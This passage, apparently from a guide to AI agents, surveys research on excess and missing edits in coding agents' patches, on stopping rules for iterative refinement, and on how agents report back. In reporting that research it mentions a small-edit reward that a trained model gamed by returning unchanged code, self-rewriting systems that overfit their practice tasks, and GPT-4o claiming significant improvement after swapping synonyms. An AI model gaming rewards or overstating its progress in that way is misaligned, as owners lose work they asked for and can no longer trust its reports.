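Real requests have no planted fault to reverse, so Goel and colleagues examined the finished patch block by block. They collected 7,660 successful patches from 18 models working as coding agents. Most came from SWE-bench Verified, the collection of Python bug reports that Gloaguen and colleagues also used, and 932 came from DeepSWE, which has longer tasks in five programming languages. They split each patch into blocks of neighbouring changed lines, restored the old lines one block at a time, and reran the tests. If a test then failed, the patch needed that block.

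In the paper's example, a function that reads dates should return nothing when given empty text, but it raises an error. An agent's patch has four blocks: a check on the input's type, the repair, a renamed variable and a line that logs debugging information. The tests fail if the repair is removed but still pass if any one of the other blocks is removed, so one of the four blocks counts as needed.

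Size alone can make an agent's patch look more wasteful than it is. On SWE-bench Verified, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developers who originally fixed the same bugs. Outside test files, it changed only 1.09 times as many, or 0.86 times as many if only code counts. Of the edits that went beyond needed code, 61% were to tests, 13% were to documentation, 21% were unneeded code, and the rest were comments and formatting.

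On average, 88.7% of the code blocks in an agent's patch were needed to pass the tests, compared with 86.4% in a developer's. Eleven models left significantly less unneeded code than the developers, four showed no clear difference, and three, all versions of Gemini Flash, left more. On the longer tasks, the averages were closer, at 79.7% for agents and 78.5% for developers, and most of the extra edits were code.

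The added tests were of some use. When the researchers put 1,962 small artificial bugs into the patched programs, the agents' tests caught 68.1% of them, compared with 45.6% for the tests already in the same files. An owner may welcome an unrequested test that checks the report's figures after a speed-up, but it is still more to read.

Agents wrote 83% of the 3,987 unneeded code blocks on SWE-bench Verified while writing the fix itself, and only 154 blocks while exploring or debugging. Removing forgotten debugging lines would therefore eliminate few of the unneeded blocks. As noted earlier, most of the code that agents leave behind changes how the program behaves.

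Models that are better at solving tasks don't necessarily leave less unneeded code. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash solved almost the same share of the SWE-bench Verified tasks, but Sonnet left 0.34 unneeded code blocks per task and Gemini left 1.23. On the longer tasks, the models that solved more tended to leave more unneeded code.

### What counts as needed

The comparison with developers depends on how the researchers decide whether a patch needs a block of code. A third of the developers' blocks were unneeded when judged by the tests alone, mostly in larger patches. Many of these blocks surely had a purpose that the tests didn't cover.

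Goel and colleagues therefore added a stricter check. For each block that could be removed without making the tests fail, a language model wrote short scripts that called the changed code and printed the results. They ran these scripts on the full patch, on the patch without the block, and on the developer's version. If removing the block changed the results, and the full patch's results matched those of the developer's version, they now counted the block as needed. They also tried a looser rule that didn't require this match.

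| A block counts as needed if | Agents | Developers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A test fails without it | 88.7% | 86.4% | +2.3 points |
| A test fails without it, or it makes the program behave as the developer's version does | 92.5% | 97.0% | −4.5 points |
| A test fails without it, or it changes behavior in any way | 97.8% | 97.0% | +0.8 points |

The order reverses in the second row and again in the third. The second row favors developers because each patch is compared with the developer's own version. Every developer block that changes behavior therefore passes, while an agent's block passes only if the agent chose the same behavior as the developer. The third row has the opposite bias, since agents get credit for changes that nobody wanted. The figures don't show whether agents or developers write more excess code, but the gap is under five points whichever rule applies.

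For the slow page, a useful check has to measure speed. It also has to specify how fast the page must be, because otherwise an agent that has added a cache (Step B) can't tell whether the patch needs the cache.

Removing one block at a time can also mislead. Suppose the patch contains both Step A and the cache. If the agent removes Step A and times a visit that uses the cached copy, the page still loads quickly, so Step A seems unnecessary too. But with both removed, the page takes 8.0 seconds again. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss such pairs. The agent can avoid this mistake by leaving each unneeded block out while it checks the next, and by timing a first visit as well as a repeat one.

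### Why the two measurements seem to clash

Zhu and colleagues found that over-editing was widespread, while Goel and colleagues found that agents' code was about as necessary as developers' code. Both results can be true because the studies set different tasks and measured different things.

The first study used single functions with a known repair of one or two lines. Models had to return the function in their reply, which makes it easy to rewrite all of it. The agents in the second study worked in complete projects and mostly edited files by replacing chosen passages. This may encourage smaller edits, although neither study tested that. The studies also judged edits by different standards. An edit can be far larger than the smallest possible repair and still be no more wasteful than what a developer would have written.

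Block-by-block testing can also count unneeded lines as needed. If the 60 lines that GPT-5.4 added surrounded the one line that mattered, the method could treat them all as a single block. The tests would fail without that block, so all of it would count as needed. A patch with only one code block automatically scores 100%, and half of the developers' patches and 62% of Claude Sonnet 5's had only one. Among patches with several code blocks, agents averaged about 75% and developers about 73%. These averages are still close to each other, but well below the headline figures.

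Excess distance has the opposite fault because it counts every additional token, even those in a sound repair that differs from the expected one. The slow page has no known minimal patch, so the agent can only take its own patch apart and test the pieces. It can split large blocks into smaller pieces to limit the problem they cause.

### Cleaning up a finished patch

The simplest way to remove excess code before the owner sees it, stopping the agent as soon as its own tests pass, does little. In the 3,031 patches that Goel and colleagues could rewind to that moment, the share of needed code rose only from 70.0% to 71.0%, because most of the unneeded code was already there. Afterwards, the agents mostly edited tests, documentation and settings, or made changes that they later undid.

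They also tried two ways of removing code from finished patches. In a self-audit, the model or a closely related one receives the request and the finished patch, has to justify each piece, and removes any it can't justify. In test-based pruning, a program removes each block in turn and leaves it out if the agent's tests and the project's existing tests still pass. The researchers scored both methods by their stricter check. In the table, precision is the share of removed blocks that were unneeded, and recall is the share of unneeded blocks that were removed.

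| Method | Precision | Recall | Patches that still worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-audit | 65.7% | 35.5% | 98.2% |
| Test-based pruning | 46.3% | 67.3% | 89.1% |

Pruning finds nearly twice the share of the excess, but more than half of what it removes is needed, and it breaks about one patch in nine. Most of its mistakes involved blocks whose behavior neither set of tests covered. It also applied to only 2,495 of 6,724 patches, so the two rows describe different sets of patches. The other patches lacked a suitable test command or didn't pass reliably.

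On the slow page, pruning without a timing test would delete Step A, so it is safer to treat the blocks that the tests don't need as candidates for removal. The agent can review each one, remove those it can't justify, and mention any doubtful ones it keeps. A self-audit alone would miss about two thirds of the excess, perhaps because a model that thought a check was worth adding can usually justify it afterwards.

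Luo, Keung and colleagues first found that successful patches from those 28 systems had a median of 122% more changed lines than the developers' patches, close to the ratio that Goel and colleagues found. Systems that repeatedly revised their patches wrote much larger ones. The researchers then trained a separate, fairly small model, RECAP, to take a bug report, the relevant code and a finished patch, and write a shorter patch that does the same job.

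They tested RECAP on patches from four systems. On average, it cut the patches from 242% more changed lines than the developers' to 4% more. In nearly every setting, the number of solved tasks stayed the same or rose, by as many as 42 out of 500. It can rise because RECAP also reads the bug report and sometimes corrects a wrong patch. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much stronger general model given the same material but no special training, also shortened the patches but lost 29 to 44 solved tasks per system.

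RECAP can rewrite every patch, rewrite only those that another model judges safe to change, or keep the original whenever the shorter version fails the tests. The third option guarantees that no solved task becomes unsolved, but in the experiment it relied on the benchmark's tests, which an agent doing real work wouldn't have. The count of changed lines also includes test code, so some of the reduction may come from dropping tests that a developer would have wanted to keep.

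### When a model edits another model's code

The amount of excess can also depend on who wrote the original. One assistant may repair a page that another built, and models differ in style just as programmers do. In *CROCODIL*, Zhong, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026) tested whether this matters by having five models write their own versions of functions from real projects in the language Rust. Each model then made the same requested change to every version, including its own.

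The four open models usually changed their own code less than code from the other models. They did so in 14 of 16 comparisons, by up to 14%, and seven of the differences were statistically significant. In one case, Olmo3 7B shortened the name "tmp_dir" to "td" in a function written by Qwen3.5, which nobody had asked for. Claude Haiku 4.5, the only closed model in the study, didn't follow the pattern. The researchers tested none of the largest models, so an owner who uses one of those has little reason yet to avoid mixing assistants.

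A strict instruction to leave names, structure and style alone had little effect on Olmo3 7B. Its edits became slightly smaller on code from three of the five models and larger on code from the other two. Zhong and colleagues then trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training favours those that score higher. They multiplied a score for passing the tests by a score for making a small edit:

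small-edit score = 1 / (1 + 0.33 × model's edit ÷ developer's edit)

Edit size here combines the number of characters and lines changed. After training, the model's edits were about half as large. It also passed all the tests more often on code written by the four other models, but less often on its own code.

But the trained model also left more work undone. It returned the code unchanged in about 20% of cases, and it often failed to use a new name in the rest of a function. In one task that required replacing one error type with another, it kept the old type, while the untrained model made the change correctly.

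The scoring rule helps explain why the model might leave code unchanged. A correct edit scores 1 / 1.33, or 0.75, if it is the same size as the developer's, and 0.60 if it is twice as large. Unchanged code gets nearly full marks for size, and if it still builds and passes the old tests, it earns 0.6 of the test score, for a total of almost 0.60. A model that can't keep its edit close to the developer's size gains almost nothing by attempting the change. Any measure that rewards small edits has to penalize unfinished work more than this rule does, or it will replace excessive edits with missing ones.

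### Edits that are missing

Taking a patch apart can't reveal a missing edit, because it examines only what the agent wrote. Ordinary tests often don't catch missing edits either, especially missing deletions. *To Add Is Machine, To Delete Is Human* (Ebrahimi, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) found that models tend to keep code that a change should remove, which it calls deletion avoidance.

They compared patches from five leading models with the developers' patches for the same bugs. Even on the 197 tasks that all five models solved, each model left in place, on average, 28% to 35% of what the developer had deleted in a task. The models edited the right file for more than 92% of the deletions, but removed the exact line for only about half.

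Many patches instead kept the old code and added a condition that bypasses it. The researchers call this "Guard-and-Go", and a language model gave that label to 29.0% of the patches that passed the tests. In the most common form, the new condition handles the reported case and all other cases still go through the old code.

In a lazy version of Step A, the agent could leave the repeated query in the page and add a test that skips it when the result is already available. The page would load quickly, but the next programmer would have to work out whether the query still serves a purpose. Such a patch does too little and is often too long as well. The typical passing "Guard-and-Go" patch was 1.67 times the size of the developer's. An assistant makes the same mistake with a memo if it leaves an outdated sentence in place and adds another saying the first no longer applies.

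To see how much the tests were missing, Ebrahimi and colleagues chose 34 tasks in which the developer had deleted a lot of code, and added a check that fails if a particular piece of the old code remains. Four newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, passed the original tests in 63.2% of attempts and both those and the new check in 41.9%, so a third of the patches that passed the original tests still contained the old code. This overstates the number of bad patches, because a different but sound repair could keep code that the developer removed.

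The researchers then built CanItDelete, a set of 200 tasks that require only deletion. Each task provides the full file and a short request, so the model doesn't have to invent anything or consult other files. Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest of the twelve models, at 79.0%, and the weakest scored 18.0%. The tasks are hard cases chosen from about 79,000 real deletions, and each requires cuts in at least three separate places. Current models probably do better when removing a single line.

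Most of the failures left some of the required code in place. Explicitly telling models to delete it rather than work around it changed the success rate by at most 2.5 points in either direction. Only giving them the exact lines to remove helped every model tested that way. With this help, Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded on 97.7% of the 173 tasks it attempted, but GPT-5.6 Sol rose only from 74.0% to 80.5%. GPT-5.6 Sol then removed nearly all the required code, but often also deleted neighbouring lines or added new ones. An agent can therefore improve at removing what it should without improving at leaving the rest alone, which suggests that these are separate skills.

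After finishing Step A, an agent can look for missing deletions by checking what its change made useless. If a helper function existed only to run the repeated query, nothing calls it now, so removing it completes the repair. Removing a function that was already useless before the owner wrote "make it faster" falls outside the request.

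## Deciding when further improvement should stop

After Step A, the page loads in 2.4 seconds and the agent could hand it back. It could also go on to the cache in Step B and then the large rewrite in Step C. There is nearly always something left to improve, so an agent that waits until it runs out of ideas will usually stop too late.

An agent could stop when the page meets the owner's standard, when the next gain would take more effort than it is worth, when a gain is too small to distinguish from chance variation in the measurements, when it is making little change from round to round, or after a fixed number of rounds. Each rule has some merit, and on the slow page they lead to different stopping points.

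### Stopping at the standard

If an AI agent is asked to speed up a web page and knows what load time would satisfy the owner, it should normally stop once the page reaches that time. The owner then decides how fast is enough, and the agent can check the result by timing the page.

The standard can also be impossible to meet, as it is for the owner who promised one second. An agent that kept going until it met the standard might never finish, so the agent should first work out how much time could be saved.

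Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the most that work on one part of a program can achieve. If a part takes up a share p of the running time and becomes s times faster, the whole program becomes faster by this factor:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

The query takes 6.0 of the page's 8.0 seconds, so p is 0.75. Step A cuts the query to 0.4 seconds, which makes it 15 times faster. The formula gives an overall speed-up of 1 / (0.25 + 0.05), or 3.33, so the page now takes 8.0 / 3.33, or 2.4 seconds. p / s can't fall below zero however fast the query becomes, so the speed-up can't exceed 1 / 0.25, or 4, and work on the query alone can't bring the page below 2.0 seconds.

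After Step A, the query accounts for 0.4 of the remaining 2.4 seconds, while drawing the table takes 1.5. An agent that kept tuning the query because its first success came there could save at most another 0.4 seconds. Step B saves one second, so at least 0.6 seconds must come from outside the query. The cache therefore has to store parts of the finished table as well as the query's results.

*Accelerate Bench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests coding agents on 32 scientific programs and builds in the same limit. It times each program's entire workload, so an agent that speeds up one part gets credit only in proportion to that part's share of the total time.

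### Weighing the next gain against its cost

Often the agent doesn't know the standard, or the owner has none. It can then weigh the benefits of each step against its drawbacks, and stop before the first step that isn't worth taking.

To compare the two sides, the agent has to measure them in the same unit. Suppose people open the report 100 times on each of 250 working days a year, and every new line of code takes two minutes of somebody's time over that year to review and work around. Step A then saves readers 25,000 × 5.6 seconds, or about 39 hours, and takes 24 minutes of a programmer's time. The table repeats the calculation for all three steps and for a quieter and a busier page.

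| | Step A | Step B | Step C | Last step worth doing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programmers' time per year | 0.4 h | 1.3 h | 20 h | |
| Readers' time saved, 10 visits a day | 3.9 h | 0.7 h | 0.2 h | A |
| Readers' time saved, 100 visits a day | 38.9 h | 6.9 h | 2.1 h | B |
| Readers' time saved, 1,000 visits a day | 389 h | 69 h | 20.8 h | C, barely |

This rule is useful because it takes into account how much the report matters. A rewrite that would be absurd for a report with ten visits a day is just about worth doing for one with a thousand.

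The calculation overstates the value of the later steps, however. It treats 3,600 one-second waits, spread over hundreds of people, as equal to an hour of one programmer's work. It also counts savings that readers may not notice, such as the 0.3 seconds from Step C, and leaves out the risk that the cache will show old figures.

### Telling a gain from noise

The page's load time varies even when the page hasn't changed. Suppose timings of the same version typically differ from their average by 0.2 seconds. If the agent times the page once before a step and once after, both timings are uncertain, so the difference between them typically differs from the true gain by 0.2 × √2, or about 0.28 seconds.

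The typical timing error hardly matters for Step A, which saves 5.6 seconds, and Step B's gain of 1.0 second is more than three times the error. Step C saves 0.3 seconds, about the same as the error, so a single timing after Step C would be slower than a single timing before it roughly one time in seven. An agent that relies on single timings and ignores any gain it can't tell from noise would therefore stop after Step B.

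But the agent can time the page more than once. With ten timings of each version, the typical error falls to 0.09 seconds, so a gain of 0.3 seconds is easy to distinguish from noise, and the agent would accept Step C. Ruling out noise keeps the owner from paying for an improvement that doesn't exist, but it doesn't show that a real improvement is worth having.

When Liu and colleagues timed 32 unmodified programs with their own procedure, the programs appeared to run at between 0.923 and 1.017 times their original speed. An agent that reports a 1% speed-up from one run has therefore probably measured only timing noise.

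Discarding every change whose effect is too small to distinguish from noise can also discard useful ones. One change made a program only 1.01 times as fast by itself, but 6.4 times as fast once another change was in place. An agent that tried it first would have discarded it. If there is good reason to expect a change to help, the agent should try it again after the other repairs.

### Waiting for changes to die down, and counting rounds

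When a task has no time limit, an agent that repeatedly revises a text can compare each version with the last and stop when they hardly differ. This rule relies on the text itself, so it needs no standard or score.

A limit on the number of rounds is cruder, but it guarantees that the work ends and makes the bill predictable. Any agent that runs unattended needs one as a backstop, whatever other stopping rule it uses. However, somebody has to choose the number before seeing the page. For an owner who wants the page to load in three seconds, one round is right, and two more would add 640 lines.

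| Rule | What the agent has to know | Where it stops on the slow page |
|---|---|---|
| The page meets the standard | The load time the owner would accept | After A for 3 s, after B for 1.5 s, never for 1 s |
| The next gain isn't worth its cost | How many people use the page, and how much work new code makes | After A, B or C, depending on the number of visits |
| The gain is lost in noise | How much load times vary | After B with single timings, after C with ten of each |
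| The output stops changing | What to compare | Not within these steps, since each one changes the code |
| A fixed number of rounds | Nothing | After A for one round, B for two, C for three |

An agent that stops when it sees no changes would stop almost at once if it compared the report's figures instead of the code, because the figures should be the same after every step. It would stop even if the page still took 7.8 seconds.

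Another drawback of the noise rule and the change rule is that the agent has to carry out a step before it can measure what the step achieved. Writing Step C takes an agent a few minutes, so this does little harm if the agent then discards the rewrite. It does harm if the agent hands over the rewrite just because it is the latest version.

### When a threshold is the best rule

In *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models*, Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026) worked out mathematically when a model should stop revising a program it has written. After each round, tests score the program between 0 and 1 based on its running time and memory use, and a program that fails the tests gets 0. The model can then stop or use more resources on another round, up to a fixed limit.

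The result depends on five assumptions. Every round costs the same amount, c. The system keeps the best program so far, so its score, x, never falls. A better program now never leads to a worse expected result after the next round. The expected gain from another round shrinks as x rises. The value of the finished program is proportional to its score and equals βx, where β is the value of a perfect program.

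The proof starts with the last possible round and works backwards. When only one more round is possible, the model should take it if the expected gain is worth more than c. The gain shrinks as the score rises, so the model should take the extra round only if its score is below a single threshold.

With several rounds left, continuing might seem more attractive, because the model could get lucky and then carry on from a better position. The threshold early in the process therefore can't be lower than the one at the end. But it can't be higher either. Once the score has reached the final threshold, it can never drop below it again, so every later round would also cost more than it is expected to gain. Having more rounds available adds nothing, and the same threshold applies throughout. The model should stop as soon as:

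β × (expected gain in score from one more round) ≤ c

Under these assumptions, weighing the next gain against the effort it requires produces a fixed standard, and the agent only has to check whether it has met that standard. Simon's house seller did something similar by choosing a price in advance.

As an invented example, suppose each round is expected to close a fifth of the gap between the current score and a perfect score of 1. Each round costs one cent, as Hammar and colleagues estimated for Claude Haiku 4.5. If a perfect program is worth ten cents, the model should stop at a score of 0.5, because the next round would add 0.1 to the score, which is worth only the one cent it costs. If a perfect program is worth a dollar, the model should stop at 0.95.

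To test the policy, the researchers had three small commercial models revise solutions to 50 programming tasks for ten rounds each. Most of the improvement came in the first three or four rounds, while the total cost rose steadily. They estimated the expected gains from this data and tried the resulting thresholds on 50 other tasks. For each of the three models and each of four values of β, the threshold gave a higher average value, after costs, than any fixed number of rounds from one to six. The best fixed number varied and was lower when quality was worth little. A policy that learned its threshold as it went along also did worse than the threshold estimated in advance.

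The test favored the policy in two ways. First, the new tasks resembled the ones used to estimate the gains, whereas the owner of a slow page has only that page to estimate from. Second, the test counted only the model provider's charges, from a quarter of a cent to one cent a round. If each round also took ten cents' worth of the owner's reading time, the threshold in the example with the one-dollar program would fall from 0.95 to 0.45, so an agent that counts only its own running costs will continue for much too long.

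The slow page doesn't fit the assumption that every step takes the same amount of work, since its steps take 12, 40 and 600 lines. The rule still works here because each step gains less than the one before and takes more work, so no later step can make up for a poor one. The change that gave a 1.01-times improvement alone and a 6.4-times improvement combined with other changes is a more serious exception. When gains can grow from one round to the next, an agent that looks only one round ahead may stop just before the best round.

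### Choosing which version to return

A model that keeps its best version needs a reliable score to choose it by. In *When Is Enough Enough in Self-Evolving LLM Systems?*, Yin, Liu and Qi (2026) studied systems that repeatedly rewrite their own instructions and test each version on the same practice tasks. With enough rounds, such a system can find a version that exploits quirks of those tasks and does worse on new ones. The researchers therefore treat when to stop and which version to return as separate decisions.

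Watching the score isn't enough to decide when to stop. The system keeps its old version whenever a new one fails to beat it, so the score stays flat whether the rejected versions were nearly as good or much worse, and a flat stretch can end in another improvement. Yin and colleagues instead compare the old and new versions task by task. For each task, X is 1 if only the new version succeeds, −1 if only the old one does, and 0 if they do equally well. The method then works like a bet that useful improvement has ended. It starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it, for every task, by:

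1 + λ × (ε − X)

Here ε is the smallest average gain worth having, set at 0.01, and λ is the size of the bet. With λ at 0.2, a task on which nothing changes multiplies the stake by 1.002, a task that gets worse by 1.202, and a task that gets better by 0.802. The system stops when the stake reaches 20. If new versions did exactly as well as old ones on all of 200 tasks, the stake would reach 20 in the eighth round. The method opens a fresh bet every round so that early successes don't hide a later stall. It estimates that improvement ended when the most successful bet began, and returns the version from just before then.

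In one run on quiz questions, the method stopped after round 4 of a planned 40 and returned the version from round 1. This used 91.6% fewer tokens, the units of text that providers charge for. The round 1 version answered 82.43% of new questions correctly, compared with 82.00% for the version from the full run. Token savings on the three main sets of tasks ranged from 48.4% to 91.6%. But the guarantee against stopping too soon is fairly weak. If every round were still worthwhile, the method would run for an average of at least 20 rounds before stopping by mistake, which is only half the planned length of that run.

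*Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (Shrivastava, 2026) tests a stopping signal that takes less compute. In its setup, one model writes an answer, a second model criticizes it, and the first model rewrites it. The rule turns each draft into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and stops the process when the meaning has barely changed for two rounds in a row. On 60 test questions, the rule used 38% fewer tokens than always running six rounds. There was no detectable difference in quality, but the scores were too noisy to rule out a small loss.

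Adding a quality check to every round made the loop stop after an average of 2.4 rounds instead of 3.9. But the loop with checks used 129% more tokens than running all six rounds, because the checks used more tokens than skipping rounds saved.

The first draft scored at least as well as the sixth. Picking the highest-scoring draft for each question would have raised the average score by 0.115 on a scale from 0 to 1, far more than any stopping rule did. Part of that gain is due to chance, because random errors in scoring inflate the highest of several scores. The same small model also wrote and judged the drafts, and a stronger one might revise better. Still, like Yin and colleagues' result, this one supports having an agent keep its earlier versions and be prepared to return one of them.

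This helps the page's owner. If the agent builds Step C in a separate copy and finds that the step saves 0.3 seconds, it can return the version with Step A alone and mention what it tried.

### What models do when nobody stops them

In January 2025 the data scientist Max Woolf asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet for a short Python program and then replied four times with a request to write better code. The last version ran about 100 times faster than the first, but the third revision was slower than the second, and the program had gained monitoring features that a short script doesn't need. Most of the speedup came in the final round, so an agent that stopped when the code first got slower would have missed it.

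Prose tends to settle down sooner. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, had GPT-5.5 revise 50 summaries of research papers ten times each, always with the same instruction to improve the writing and keep the content. They measured the share of the text that changed in each round t, and the average closely followed a curve:

change = 0.0585 × e^(−0.923t) + 0.0070

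The first part shrinks by about 60% every round, so almost nothing is left after a few rounds. The second part stays at 0.7% and consists of small changes to punctuation and phrasing that continue indefinitely. With the model's usual settings, 94% of the summaries came back unchanged at least once within the ten rounds, but only 56% came back unchanged in the last round, so a model can rewrite a sentence that it left alone the round before.

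Other models keep making changes without settling on a final version. In Stroganov's *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026), six models repeatedly rewrote their own standing instructions and could declare themselves finished at any point. Claude Opus 4.5 did so in all nine of its runs, usually within three versions. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, did so in one of nine. Stroganov let another GPT-4o run continue to 101 versions, and it still hadn't stopped. The instructions stayed at 200 to 300 words, but about 30% of the distinct words were new in each version. In one round, the model reported a significant improvement after replacing "Enhanced" with "Unbounded" and "Adaptive" with "Dynamic".

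The models that stopped also tested more and rejected more of their drafts. Claude Opus 4.5 held about 14 trial conversations for each version and rejected 72% of its drafts, while GPT-4o held about three and rejected 4%. The wording of the task seemed to matter too. Models stopped by themselves in 15 of 18 runs when they had no assigned goal, but in only 7 of 18 when told to create a better version of themselves. Like an ordinary request to make something better, that goal set no end point. But a model revising its own instructions has no user waiting and no code to break, so these rates may not carry over to ordinary requests.

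Coding agents often keep working after their code is correct. In *Termination Lag*, Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026) saved the code after every step of each run and later checked it with tests the agent never saw. In their main comparisons, a median of 35% to 60% of the steps in successful runs came after the first correct patch. In those steps, the agents mostly ran tests, wrote new ones or read more code. Some of this checking is sensible because an agent can't see the hidden tests, and the checking doesn't give the owner anything more to read.

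Further edits to a correct patch can break it. In 1% to 8% of runs that reached a correct patch, the agent later broke it and submitted the broken version. In another 3% to 31%, the agent broke the patch and then repaired it. An agent that has a working version should save a copy before trying to improve it.

Reviewers can also keep an agent working. In *Adversarial Review*, one model reviews the agent's work and a second criticises the review. The work is finished only if both find nothing wrong at the first attempt. Otherwise the agent edits and faces another review. This set-up produced the 32-line astropy patch that failed, whereas the agent working without reviewers passed with 24 lines. Under such a rule, any plausible worry about a case that nobody mentioned is a reason to continue.

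Yet the reviewers helped overall. Across 500 tasks, the pass rate was 75.2% with them and 71.6% without, although using them took about 4.5 times as many tokens. In one task, two other methods produced patches of 45 and 50 lines that treated the symptom and failed, while the reviewed agent found the underlying cause and fixed it in about 20 lines. It would make sense to keep the reviewers but have them sort their objections, so that only faults in what was requested can delay finishing. The paper suggests adding a reviewer that checks scope.

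Code quality can decline over repeated rounds of work, even when each round is necessary. In Orlanski, Roy and colleagues' *SlopCodeBench* (2026), agents built a program and then extended it several times as new requirements arrived. In 77% of the runs, more of the program's complexity ended up in functions that were already complicated, and in 75.5% the share of repetitive or needlessly long code grew. Agents instructed to write cleaner code produced better code at first, but its quality then declined just as fast.

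The study doesn't show that repeated polishing makes code worse, because those agents were adding features. Jiang and colleagues' agents, which only restructured code, made most of their gains in the first round. But the owner of the page will probably want other changes next month, and whoever makes them will have to work around anything left over from Step C.

### Stopping too soon

Agents also stop while large gains remain. *Agentic Auto-Scheduling* (Merouani, Kara Bernou and Baghdadi, 2025) had language models suggest ways to rearrange the loops in 30 small scientific programs, each run with five input sizes. A compiler, the software that turns code into machine instructions, checked that each suggestion was safe and timed the result. The last column applies the average speed-up to a program that initially takes 8.0 seconds to run.

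| Rounds | Average speed-up | Time for an 8.0-second program |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 times | 5.7 s |
| 10 | 2.15 times | 3.7 s |
| 30 | 2.68 times | 3.0 s |
| 75 | 3.06 times | 2.6 s |

When the main model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, could choose when to stop, it often quit long before round 30. It tended to stop after one large gain, apparently to avoid undoing it, or after several failures in a row. The researchers could tell it to continue each time, and it reached roughly the full 30-round speed-up only after they had overridden five attempts to stop. Starting again from scratch helped even more. The best of five separate runs typically reached 3.54 times the original speed, because a new run could escape a dead end where the old one was stuck.

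Gemini 2.0 Flash is now an old model, but newer models also stop while improvements remain. In a small experiment in Cui, Ma and colleagues' *PERFOPT-Bench* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 sped up a program until they stopped on their own, then wrote a summary for a fresh session. In all eight trials, the second session made the program faster still, by a factor of 1.02 to 2.48. However, the second session added working time, and the researchers didn't test whether one longer session would have done as well.

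Liu and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. Claude Sonnet 5.5 made every one of the 32 programs at least 1.25 times as fast, so all of them could be improved. Fourteen of the other agents, given the same eight hours, fell short of that speedup in 125 of the 412 cases where their programs were correct. Some of these agents may have lacked the skill to find the gains, but the owner is left with a slow program whatever the reason.

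An output that has stopped changing isn't necessarily good, because the model may have run out of ideas while the output could still be improved. An agent that misses the repeated query might tidy the code that draws the table, get the page down to 7.8 seconds, and then return the same code every round. Similarly, GPT-5.5 stopped changing the summaries it had revised, but another editor might still improve them. A separate model did prefer the final version in all ten cases it judged, which is evidence of quality that the lack of changes could not provide.

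A measure of change can also miss changes that matter to a reader. One of Shrivastava's questions was whether two plants are both genera, and the correct answer was no. The first draft had 16 words and the fourth had 162. The fourth draft was 52 words longer than the third, but the rule measured almost no change in meaning and stopped there.

When an agent is speeding up a slow page, it can check where the remaining load time goes. If one query still takes 6.0 of the remaining 7.8 seconds, the page can still get much faster, however many rounds have passed without progress. The agent should then look for another approach, or start a fresh session with a note of what has failed. If the page loads in 2.4 seconds and the owner wanted three, the agent can stop even though it knows how to save another second.

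### Handing the work back

An agent can stop because it has met the standard, because the next step isn't worth the effort, or because it is stuck. Each reason calls for a different response from the owner, who can't tell which one applies if the agent reports only "done". The agent should therefore report why it stopped and what it left undone, along with the new load time and the effort that further improvement would take.

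For the slow page, the whole report can be short:

"The report now loads in about 2.4 seconds instead of 8.0, averaged over ten loads on the test server. It was running the same database query repeatedly, and I fixed that in 12 lines. I stopped there because you said visitors were giving up, and this should be fast enough to keep them. Storing a copy of the finished report would cut the load time to roughly 1.4 seconds, but it would take about 40 more lines and readers might see slightly old figures. I can add that if you'd like."

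The message separates what the agent measured from what it estimates, so the owner won't promise a client 1.4 seconds based on an estimate. It also explains where the timing comes from, since the page may be slower on a visitor's phone. It omits step C because this owner is very unlikely to want it. An owner who had asked for one second would need to know about step C and that it reaches only 1.1 seconds.

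If the agent is stuck, its failed attempts become the most useful part of the report. Cui and colleagues requested a summary between sessions that covered what the first agent had tried, how each attempt turned out and why the agent had stopped. If a page still takes 7.8 seconds, the agent should write a similar note: "I made the table draw slightly faster, but the page still takes 7.8 seconds. Most of that is a database query I couldn't speed up, so someone who knows the database should look at it."

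## Tidying prose without rewriting it

An assistant that tidies a memo can't check its work the way a coding agent can, by timing a page before and after a change and running tests to see whether the figures are still right. A spelling checker will catch "untill", but no program reports an error when an edit drops a "perhaps" or makes the writer sound colder. Careful readers may also disagree about what is out of place, so a request to "tidy" the memo doesn't specify exactly what to change.

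The wording also belongs to its author in a way that most code doesn't. The owner of the slow page probably doesn't care how the database query is written, as long as it quickly returns the right figures. But the colleague will put their name on the memo, and people who know them will notice if it sounds like someone else.

### Levels of editing

Professional editors often get vague requests too, and they divide their work into levels. The first two columns below follow *Definitions of editorial skills* by Editors Canada, an association of editors. The third adds a stopping point for each level.

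| Level | What the editor does | When the work is finished |
|---|---|---|
| Proofreading | Corrects small errors, such as misspellings, after layout | No mechanical errors remain |
| Copy editing | Corrects grammar, spelling, punctuation and usage, and checks consistency | The text is correct and agrees with itself |
| Stylistic editing | Clarifies meaning, improves flow and removes jargon | Each sentence is clear and suits its readers |
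| Structural editing | Reorders, cuts or expands material | The right material is there, in the right order |

Editors Canada lists rewriting as a separate skill. It also expects editors to preserve the intended meaning in all their changes.

An assistant can finish one level without asking whether the memo could be improved further. CIEP's *What is copyediting?*, from the UK's Chartered Institute of Editing and Proofreading, takes a similar view. It judges copyediting by whether the text is "fit for purpose within the limits of their brief". The institute rejects some people's view that a copyeditor should catch a fixed percentage of errors, partly because not everyone agrees on what counts as an error. If money or time is short, the editor and the client agree on a lower standard of "good enough".

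Editors Canada's *Professional Editorial Standards* tells editors to settle the level of editing before they start, because clients sometimes ask for a different level from the one the text needs. That makes sense for a book, which may take weeks to edit. With a short memo, the assistant can do the light edit and offer to do the rest, as it could with Steps A and B on the slow page.

The word "tidy" is a slight reason to start with light edits. CIEP (2024) uses "tidied up" for the errors that remain at the proof stage, after the editing is done. But most people who write "tidy this up" aren't editors, and some of them mean much heavier editing.

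### One paragraph at three levels

Suppose the colleague's memo contains this paragraph of 40 words:

> The new scanners wont arrive untill May, which is 3 weeks later then we planned. Honestly, I'm fed up with the supplier. At this point in time we should maybe hire two scanners, because the April stock count can't wait.

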